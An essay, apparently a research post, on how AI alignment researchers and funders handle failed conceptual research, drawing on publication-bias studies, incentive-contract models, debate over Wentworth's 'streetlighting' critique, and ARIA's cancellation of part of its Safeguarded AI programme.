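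Some people would go further and stop measuring such work against a fixed goal. A reader who reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that researchers with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim at deep scientific understanding more than at solving a given problem. On this view, the results that others call by-products are the main aim of the research. Basic science may often advance this way, but the view leaves funders with very little that would count as failure.

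Self-interest can also bias a sincere researcher. If she needs her funding renewed, she has a reason to look for signs of progress, and on a conceptual agenda there may be no measurement to check them against. One commenter on the post, who had studied cognitive biases for years, thought this kind of motivated reasoning was severely slowing alignment research. Readers usually can't tell a calculated report from a sincere but overly hopeful one, and both mislead them in the same way.

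### How often scientists write up what didn't work

Alignment researchers have no systematic data on how many of their own failures go unreported, but social scientists do. Unpublished studies are normally hard to count because nobody has a list of them. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) found an exception in a programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps a record of every experiment it runs. Researchers apply to run an experiment within a survey of a representative sample of Americans, and other academics review their proposals, so every experiment has passed a test of quality before anyone knows the result.

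Franco and her co-authors traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and writing to the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They classed 41% of the results as strong, meaning that they supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, 37% as mixed, and 22% as null, meaning that they supported few or none. About 60% of the strong results appeared in print, but only 20% of the null ones did.

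Most of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results. These rounded figures imply that journals published about 57% of the written-up null results, compared with about 63% of the strong ones. Franco and colleagues found no significant link between result and publication among the written-up studies.

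Twenty-six researchers explained in some detail why they had not written a paper about a null result. Fifteen believed that nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting. Nine gave it a lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

Fear of journal rejection matters less in alignment, where anyone can post a failed idea on a forum. Loss of interest probably matters as much as it does in social science, and perhaps more for people who think they have little time left. Conceptual researchers also have a harder time writing up a failure than these social scientists, who had a finished experiment and a number to report. The share of failures that nobody writes up could therefore be as high in alignment as in the survey programme, but the study can't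 establish that.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) reports an anonymous survey of 316 scientists about their own published findings. Of these scientists, 44% had lost confidence in at least one finding, and another 14% were not sure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence were asked about one such case, and 52% attributed the loss mainly to questionable research practices, such as selective reporting. Only 17% of the cases were on the public record, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that readers of the original article might never see.

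Those who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Worry about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No appropriate venue | 25% |
| Uncertainty about how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

The same project had invited researchers to publish signed statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes, and it received 13. About 12% of survey respondents, or roughly 38 people, had a case that would have qualified.

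The respondents were not a representative sample, and about a third worked in psychology departments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many alignment researchers doubt their own work. The reasons for silence are more useful. Only about a quarter of the silent respondents were worried about how others would see them, but more than two-thirds were not sure enough that they had been wrong. This supports the innocent explanation, which should apply even more strongly to a conceptual agenda because its authors seldom get a decisive refutation and can always suspect that another year would have been enough.

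### What an admission costs

Researchers may also be too afraid of admitting a mistake. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another team had repeated a study and failed to get the same result. The scientists expected this to harm their own reputations more than somebody else's, and Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that they overestimated the damage. Scientists who admitted being wrong also lost less reputation than those who did not. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022), however, cites other research as a sign that the fear may be justified.

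*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu et al., 2013) compared actual citations to earlier papers by authors who later had an article retracted with citations to closely matched papers by other people. After a retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

In both studies, people already know that something has gone wrong, because a replication has failed or a journal has withdrawn an article. The studies suggest that a researcher should admit an error once it is public or about to be. They don't compare admitting a failure with staying silent when nobody else has noticed it, which is the choice facing someone on a stalled conceptual agenda. They also measure reputation rather than funding, and a funder may think highly of a researcher who admits failure but still give the money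 to someone with a new theorem.

The finding about overestimated damage is the most relevant to the grantee's calculation. Suppose she believes that a failure report gives her a 30% chance of renewal, when the true figure is 50%. She will think exaggeration is worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery is below 15%, but the true threshold is 5%. Some exaggeration may therefore come from a mistaken fear of funders rather than from anything funders do.

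### Inflated records and repeated mistakes

When researchers write similar reports about stalled and successful projects, readers learn little from either. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 30% chance of making real progress, and that researchers who are making progress report partial success 90% of the time. If only 20% of stalled researchers do the same, such a report raises the funder's estimate to about 66%. If 80% of them do, it rises only to about 33%. Researchers with genuine partial successes lose the most, because an accurate report no longer distinguishes them from researchers who have stalled.

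There are few documented cases of an inflated record. Redwood's first post stood uncorrected for about four months, and the 2016 agenda appeared to have its leader's full attention for about a year. The public learned of both because the people responsible said so. Inflated records that nobody has corrected go unnoticed, so there is no way to tell whether these two are typical.

Unreported failures plausibly lead others to repeat the same work, but nobody seems to have documented a clear case of this on a conceptual agenda. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* described the problem in cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted a lot of effort on studies that others had already tried but not reported because the results were null. The commenter expected a similar but weaker tendency in alignment.

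Reporting a failure does not always prevent others from repeating it. One critic called the failure of Redwood's project wholly unsurprising, because machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying and failing to make models resist adversarial examples. Most of that work was public, and Redwood still went ahead. It had a different task in mind and hoped to invent new techniques, so it was not simply repeating an old experiment.

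Favourable reports might also attract newcomers to agendas that have stopped making progress. Another commenter guessed that, historically, persisting with irrelevant problems or doomed approaches had harmed alignment as much as choosing problems because they were easy. The commenter pointed to agendas that leading researchers had in 2018 and that had made little progress since. But recent newcomers seem to be choosing other work. According to a third commenter, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three-fifths of the articles in its short course on why alignment is difficult were about training language models with feedback.

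### Wentworth's account of the drift to easier problems

Wentworth thinks the field has already failed because of this movement away from the hard problems. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on a shared framework and then make rapid progress, but by the end of 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". He calls the cause streetlighting, after the story of a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

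His main explanation doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. In his example, Alice and Bob are new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly recognises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small results. He feels that he is making progress, and funders keep paying him because they can see that he has produced something, but can't easily measure whether it will help anyone survive. If the same thing happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on whatever yields results quickly.

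This could happen quickly at the renewal rates from the earlier example. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year funders renew 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. After two rounds, four or five people are left on the hard problems and 18 on the easy ones. About 80% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, although nobody has lied or changed their mind about which problems matter.

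Wentworth adds that many people turn away from the hard problems before any funder gets involved. Carol, his third invented researcher, begins to wonder how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and instinctively goes back to something easier. She can then justify this by saying, for example, that her work will help with near-term systems, which may solve the hard part themselves. He also suggests that a company racing to build AGI will tend to adopt the theory of safety most compatible with racing.

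His argument should trouble anyone who wants more failure reports, because the field loses Alice, the honest researcher. If she writes down what she learned, others benefit, but her candour may also make it easier for a funder to stop paying for work on her problem. A colleague who exaggerated might have kept working on it. Partial-success reports can therefore protect difficult agendas as well as hopeless ones, and outsiders often can't tell whether an agenda is difficult or hopeless.

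The evidence for this is thin. Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, and says a proper argument would run to hundreds of pages. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented. The other support comes from two people's impressions. One commenter, asked whether people really flinch in this way, said it certainly happened, and that five years earlier some had said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and they needed to eat. Another person, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety in about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. The large number of researchers who now adjust existing models fits Wentworth's account, but the arrival of capable language models could also explain it.

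### Replies to Wentworth

Critics disputed both the cause he blamed and his remedy. He blamed recruitment through university clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and wanted people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. The commenter from MATS replied that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups ranked behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites as a source of applicants. These figures are strong evidence about MATS, but they don't answer the argument about renewals, since funders could favour visible results whoever applied.

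Another objection was that Wentworth had dismissed Alice's and Bob's problems too quickly. One commenter called his view of both massively overconfident, because nobody had proved that either approach must fail, and thought people often gave up at the first apparent hurdle. Debate was an especially awkward choice for the easy problem, because Barnes and Christiano had reported an obstacle to it, and a theorem partly overcame that obstacle within a year of Wentworth's post. Bob's tangible results might have been steps towards a theorem like that.

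Some readers defended the work that Wentworth criticised. A reviewer argued that much of it was sensible prioritisation, since a problem's tractability is a good reason to work on it. Another commenter argued that theorists had been building "a castle in the clouds" until researchers began to experiment on real models, and that the worst mistake was waiting so long to start those experiments. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, also thought his dismissal of mainstream work was unfairly broad, and worried that it would make theoretical research harder to advocate.

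Leo Gao wrote the most developed reply, accusing Wentworth of comparing the field with an unattainable ideal. Gao drew a parallel with AI research, where many language specialists dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding. Academics paid little attention to GPT-2 or to the paper showing how predictably models improve with size, and both turned out to be very important. Work that seems to avoid the central problem can turn out to be the way to solve it. And if most research in every field is poor, a large amount of poor alignment research doesn't mean that the field has gone wrong.

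Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad. He worried that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular, and he thought people could often foresee that a project would stop being relevant once the rest of the problem changed. But when Gao offered interpretability as an example of experimental work that might generalise, Wentworth largely agreed. He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

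## Can a funder pay for honest failure reports without paying for failure?

A funder that wants to hear about failures can pay for reports of them. But a researcher who is paid whether she succeeds or fails has less reason to work hard. Economists have studied this problem mostly in managers and employees. A small example with invented numbers shows the main difficulty.

### What a payment for failure does to effort

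Suppose that working hard costs a researcher 10, in units that let her compare effort with money, and raises her chance of success from 20% to 50%. The funder can't see how hard she works. It pays b for a success and w for an honest report of failure. She can expect 0.5b + 0.5w − 10 if she works hard and 0.2b + 0.8w if she doesn't, so effort is worthwhile only if

0.3(b − w) ≥ 10

So b must exceed w by at least 33.3. If the funder pays nothing for failure, it can offer 33.3 for success and will spend 16.7 on average. Any increase in w requires an equal increase in b, so if the funder pays 20 for failure, it must offer 53.3 for success, and its average cost rises to 36.7.

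The funder needs w to be only as large as what she could get by hiding the failure. Suppose she could claim success instead, the funder would believe her with probability q, and she would lose nothing if it didn't. She will then be honest only if w is at least qb. Together with the condition for effort, this sets the lowest payments that work:

| Chance that the funder believes a false claim | Payment for success | Payment for an honest failure report | Average cost |
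|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 37.0 | 3.7 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 80% | 166.7 | 133.3 | 150.0 |

A funder can buy honest reports cheaply when anyone can recognise a success. Buying honesty this way becomes very expensive on a conceptual agenda, where the funder may be unable to tell a promising definition from a useless one.

However, a funder does not have to pay for every failure report. It could pay only for those that name an obstacle others can check, such as a counterexample. Suppose that a researcher who worked hard and failed can supply one 80% of the time, and one who did little can do so only 10% of the time. The hard worker now collects w with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the idle one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Effort is worthwhile if

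0.3b + 0.32w ≥ 10

and w now encourages effort. Payments of 20 for success and 12.5 for a checkable obstacle are enough, and they cost the funder 15 on average, less than it spent when it rewarded only success. Paying for failure reports weakens effort in this example only if an idle researcher who fails is more than five-eighths as likely as a hard-working one to have a report that qualifies.

The drawback is that this arrangement rewards refutations much better than stalled work. Someone who worked hard for two years and found neither a solution nor a counterexample would get nothing, although other researchers could still learn from what she tried.

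### Early warnings and cancelled projects

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employee who chooses how hard to work and then learns privately how likely his project is to succeed. He reports this to his employer, who can let the project run or cancel it.

If she uses the warning only to prepare for a bad result, for example by licensing another company's technology, she doesn't have to pay him extra to be honest. She will still see the result and can base his pay on that alone, so he gains nothing by hiding bad news. But if she cancels the project, she never learns how it would have ended, which was her evidence of how hard he worked. The best contract then pays most for a project that continues and succeeds, least for one that continues and fails, and something in between for a warning that leads to cancellation.

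The size of the middle payment depends on when the employer wants projects to stop. If she wants to cancel those with less than a 25% chance of success, the bonus for a warning should be 25% of the bonus for success. With a success bonus of 60, a warning pays 15. An employee who sees a 10% chance of success expects only 6 from carrying on, so he gives the warning, while one who sees a 40% chance expects 24 and carries on. The employer can therefore let the employee decide when to stop.

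Levitt and Snyder also found that she should promise to continue some projects she expects to lose money on. Just below the break-even point, cancelling saves little but still weakens the link between effort and reward. If she can't make that promise credibly, asking for warnings may reduce effort so much that she is better off not asking.

### Tolerance for early failure

A researcher can also work hard on something too safe. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one that might turn out better. The employer wants him to try the new method in the first period, keep it if it succeeds, and otherwise go back to the familiar one.

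The cheapest contract that gets someone to try a new method pays nothing for success in the first period, because the familiar method is more likely to produce it. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success after an early failure. It never pays for failure in the second period, since that would only encourage idleness.

Manso's contract pays for an early failure only when the familiar method is tempting and the new one is what he calls "radical". For example, suppose the familiar method works 80% of the time, while the new one works 72% of the time at first and 95% once it has succeeded. An early failure is then 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, but two successes in a row are only about 1.07 times as likely. The failure is therefore better evidence that the researcher tried the new method.

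The employer also has to commit in advance. Manso showed that a series of short contracts encourages exploration less effectively than one long contract, and sometimes can't encourage it at all. This counts against six-month grants for risky theory. But keeping people on after a failure is not always right, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as exploration.

### Looking for bad news

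*When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) models a researcher who chooses whether to look for bad news. In one example, a mathematician can try to prove a conjecture or search for a counterexample. She draws a salary while she works, and a counterexample would end the project. If reporting one pays less than the salary she would give up, she puts off looking for it. David Matolcsi did not blame salaries for his ARC colleagues' habit of putting off hard questions, but the model shows how salaries could produce such a habit without any dishonesty.

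Kuvalekar and Ravi conclude that the funder should pay either nothing for bad news or as much as for good news. Paying for bad news can make sense only if the funder starts out confident in the project, because a doubtful funder would have to pay too often. This counts against generous rewards for refuting ideas that already seemed unlikely to work. They set aside the possibility that the researcher invents bad news, but a funder of conceptual work can't ignore it.

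Kuvalekar and Ravi's equal payments conflict with Levitt and Snyder's middle payment because the two models address different problems. Levitt and Snyder's employee already has the bad news and needs a reason to reveal it, while Kuvalekar and Ravi's researcher needs a reason to look for it. A theorist whose work has stalled may need a reason to do both.

### When nobody can recognise success

All three models assume that someone can recognise a success when it happens. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the employer and employee can sign a contract that depends on the final result. In Manso's, the employer sees a success or failure in each period, and in Kuvalekar and Ravi's, good news proves that the project works.

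A funder of conceptual work may never see a later success to reward, or may see one only after others have built advanced AI. It can still tolerate early failure, but in Manso's contract the reward for later success is what stops people from taking the money and doing nothing. Without that reward, the funder must rely on researchers' reputations, their interest in the problem, or evidence of effort in the reports themselves. Interest in the problem may matter a lot here, because the models treat effort as purely unpleasant, while many people in alignment would do the work for much less than they could earn elsewhere.

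### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence for tolerant funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. HHMI, a large private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and deliverables defined in advance, and scientists whose projects failed were unlikely to have their grants renewed.

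According to MIT News, the researchers identified 73 scientists whom HHMI supported in 1993, 1994 or 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. It describes two comparison groups: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with an NIH award for highly promising projects. In the published version, Azoulay and colleagues use a single control group. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and compared how the work of the HHMI and control groups changed over time.

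HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the control group. Their research also showed signs that they were exploring new subjects, such as how often they began using new keywords to describe their work.

HHMI chose its investigators, so the weighting could not correct for any promise its reviewers noticed that did not appear in a publication record. HHMI also offered longer funding and greater freedom, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. The blog Nintil called the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true, and doubted that the model would work beyond the narrow elite HHMI supports. It noted that Azoulay was unsure how well the model could scale.

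*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, a laboratory study by Florian Ederer and Manso, better isolates the effect of the payment scheme. Participants whose pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more. However, conceptual research usually lacks the kind of score used in a laboratory task.

Neither study measured whether people reported their failures. An HHMI biologist with secure funding can drop a failed project without reporting it and publish the next one. Her funder's tolerance gives her less reason to hide the failure but no reason to write about it, so a funder that wants reports has to ask for them.

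### Stopping criteria agreed in advance

Medical researchers often decide before a trial begins what would make them end it early. An independent committee examines the interim results and can recommend stopping if the treatment is doing harm or has almost no chance of proving useful.

A theorist can't copy this exactly, but she can name a pattern of failure that would make her move on. For example, she could write, "If every measure of impact we have tried by month nine fails on the same counterexample, we will publish the list and drop this family of measures." She and the funder can agree on this without agreeing on what a solution would look like. This commitment also limits the failure to one family of measures, so nobody has to abandon the whole subject.

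The main drawback of setting concrete criteria is the time it takes. One EA Funds manager thought it could double the work of evaluating an application, which is a lot for a $40,000 grant but reasonable for a £1 million one. A criterion written on the first day may also prove foolish, so the researcher should be free to change it if she explains why in writing. A funder that took Levitt and Snyder's advice would make the criterion slightly lenient and then keep to it.

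### Review before the results are known

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before researchers collect their data, and promises to publish the paper whatever they find. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested found support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

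The format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Far more of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt the hypothesis. Still, a difference of 52 percentage points shows that journals publish many negative results once they can't reject them for being negative. The format also removes the most common reason that social scientists in Franco and colleagues' study gave for not writing up their negative results.

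A theorist has no data to collect and often changes her question as she works. She could instead register the problem, the conditions a solution must meet, the approach she will try first and the counterexamples she already knows. Reviewers would judge whether the attempt was worth making, and the journal or funder would promise to publish an account of it. Registering the plan would also prevent people from deciding after a failure that it had been vague all along.

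Reviewers would have to do their work earlier, and probably some of it twice. If two reviewers each spend two days on a plan, that takes four days of expert time before research starts. This seems reasonable for a six-month project, but waiting several months for the reviews would not be. A small field may also not have enough qualified reviewers.

### Paying people to write up and leave

X, the company that Google created for speculative technology, has tried rewarding teams for ending their own projects. Its head, Astro Teller, said in a 2016 talk that these teams received bonuses and applause from colleagues. But X can move these employees to another project, while an independent researcher who stops may have no income.

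Suppose a researcher has a $40,000 grant for six months and decides after three that the work is hopeless. If she must return the remaining $20,000, admitting this costs her half her income for the period. If the funder lets her keep one month's pay (about $6,700) to write a report, she still loses more than $13,000. The simplest solution is to let her keep the $20,000, spend a few weeks on the report and use the rest of the time to start something better. The funder would spend no more than it had budgeted.

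Larger grants need a different rule. A group that reports failure with two years and £800,000 left could keep enough for three months of salaries, but should not keep the whole sum. After a critic leaves the group, the funder could also pay them to write up what they saw, as ARC did on a smaller scale by supporting Matolcsi while he wrote his posts.

A funder should put any offer to pay for honest failure reports in the grant agreement from the start. If a researcher has to ask for it, she has to reveal her doubts before she knows how the funder will respond.

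### Prizes awarded in retrospect

A funder often can't tell how useful a failure report is when it appears. Barnes and Christiano's report on debate, for example, led to a partial solution only years later. A retrospective prize can go to reports that others have used, so writers gain little from merely sounding candid.

Paul Christiano, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran several rounds of the AI Alignment Prize from late 2017, which rewarded work people had already written. A fund could similarly set aside $50,000 a year, a little more than one average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, for failure reports at least two years old. It would also need the judges' time.

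Such a prize would do little for someone who needs to pay rent next month. A one in ten chance of winning $50,000 several years from now is worth less than $5,000 to her today. Judges would also find it easier to reward a report that led to a theorem than one that helped ten people avoid a dead end, because those people may never mention that the report helped them.

### Assessment by someone outside the project

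Levitt and Snyder argue that independent auditors are valuable because they are not responsible for an organisation's current state and have no reason to hide bad news. They add that a consultant who helps change the organisation loses this advantage, and that an auditor who later discovers his own mistake has a reason to hide it. A funder should therefore change assessors from time to time and not ask the person who recommended a grant to judge its outcome.

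Sempere's evaluation of Long-Term Future Fund grants is an example, though he judged most projects by what he could find online. To assess a conceptual agenda, an evaluator would need to read the unpublished notes and question the researchers, and could then estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed on a sound approach.

If the assessment takes five days at $1,000 a day, it adds an eighth to the cost of a $40,000 grant but only about 1% to an average Alignment Project award of roughly £450,000. A funder of small grants could assess a random tenth of them and tell all its grantees in advance. Finding qualified people who are independent of the researcher is a harder problem than cost, as it is with reviewers.

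### Funders that publish their own failures

Grantees may find it easier to admit failure to a funder that publishes its own failures. Engineers Without Borders Canada began publishing annual failure reports on its development work in 2008, and GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes. Such reporting takes a few weeks of staff time and causes some embarrassment in front of donors.

An AI safety funder could usefully publish the share of grantees reporting failure who later received another grant. This wouldn't prove that reporting failure improves anyone's chance of funding, but it would correct researchers who underestimate their chances of being funded again. In a small field, readers may guess who reported failure, so the funder should give totals over several years and name people only with their agreement.

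### How ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research funding agency, recently stopped part of its own plan. Through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA set out in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against those guarantees.

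For the machine learning part of the plan, ARIA (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million to cover the entire agenda, with applications due by 1 October. It had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals when it cancelled the competition.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could withdraw so close to the deadline. He agreed quickly, and so did the chief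 executive.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of grants for applications in physical systems, such as energy networks. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than projected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA let the existing application projects finish as scheduled and considered extending a few. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director.

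ARIA handled much of this well. It stopped before spending the £18 million, named the assumption that had failed and did not punish current grantees for a change they hadn't caused. The conversation Dalrymple described suggests that people inside a programme can overlook the option of stopping until someone else mentions it.

But its first explanation was incomplete. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged" and that faster progress had altered only how the programme would pursue it. In May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised statement of the programme's aims, gave another reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient instead. This changed the programme's goal as well as its approach, and the November interview did not mention it.

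Ammann also reports that the £18 million went to the programme's mathematical tools, which include ambitious theory. She lists questions ARIA expects to keep revisiting, such as how far AI can help with formal proofs, but doesn't name a result that would lead ARIA to give up on the theory before the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's announcements are therefore good reports on assumptions about the outside world, but they don't show how ARIA would report that its own mathematics had failed.

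### Performed candour

If funders pay for candour, some researchers will pretend to be candid. They may describe their loss of hope movingly and confess to small faults, but leave out the embarrassing ones. A funder should therefore pay as little as possible for the parts of a report that readers can't check.

Even if a funder pays only for counterexamples, an applicant could propose ten weak definitions just to refute them. The best protection is review before the work begins, when an independent expert can ask whether anyone believed in the definitions. Retrospective prizes also help, because researchers are unlikely to build on the refutation of an idea nobody held.

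### Premature surrender

Generous exit payments could also lead people to give up too soon. In Levitt and Snyder's model, if a warning pays one-third as much as a success, anyone who thinks their chance of success is below one in three will stop. Most ambitious alignment agendas would fall below that threshold, including ARC's, which has about a 10% chance by Christiano's own estimate. Yet a 10% chance of solving a large part of alignment could be well worth funding.

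The risk is smaller than this comparison suggests, because researchers who continue also keep their salaries. Kuvalekar and Ravi's model shows that a salary alone can make people carry on too long. An exit payment that only replaces the income they would lose by stopping removes this reason to continue without adding a reason to quit, whereas a larger payment rewards quitting. The funder should also leave researchers free to return to the problem later.

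### Work that is easy to measure

Stopping criteria and outside assessments are easiest to apply to projects with measurable results, so they could speed up the drift towards easier problems that John Wentworth complains about. A theorist who must show results every three months will choose problems that can produce them in that time. Manso cites earlier work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showing that when an employer pays more for one task, employees give less attention to the others.

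ARIA's programme has moved in this direction. According to ARIA, teams in its newest cybersecurity competition will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build. This is a very good way to find failures in software quickly, and ARIA has good reasons to want quick results if advanced AI is near, but nobody could test a theory of agency this way.

ARIA has kept a separate budget for its long-term theoretical work, and other funders could do the same. If they compare conceptual applicants only with one another, a theorist who reports an obstacle and explains it well does not have to compete with someone who has built a working tool. Some of the money will go to hopeless agendas, but the funder can limit the loss by capping the budget and requiring every grantee who stops to write down where the work failed.
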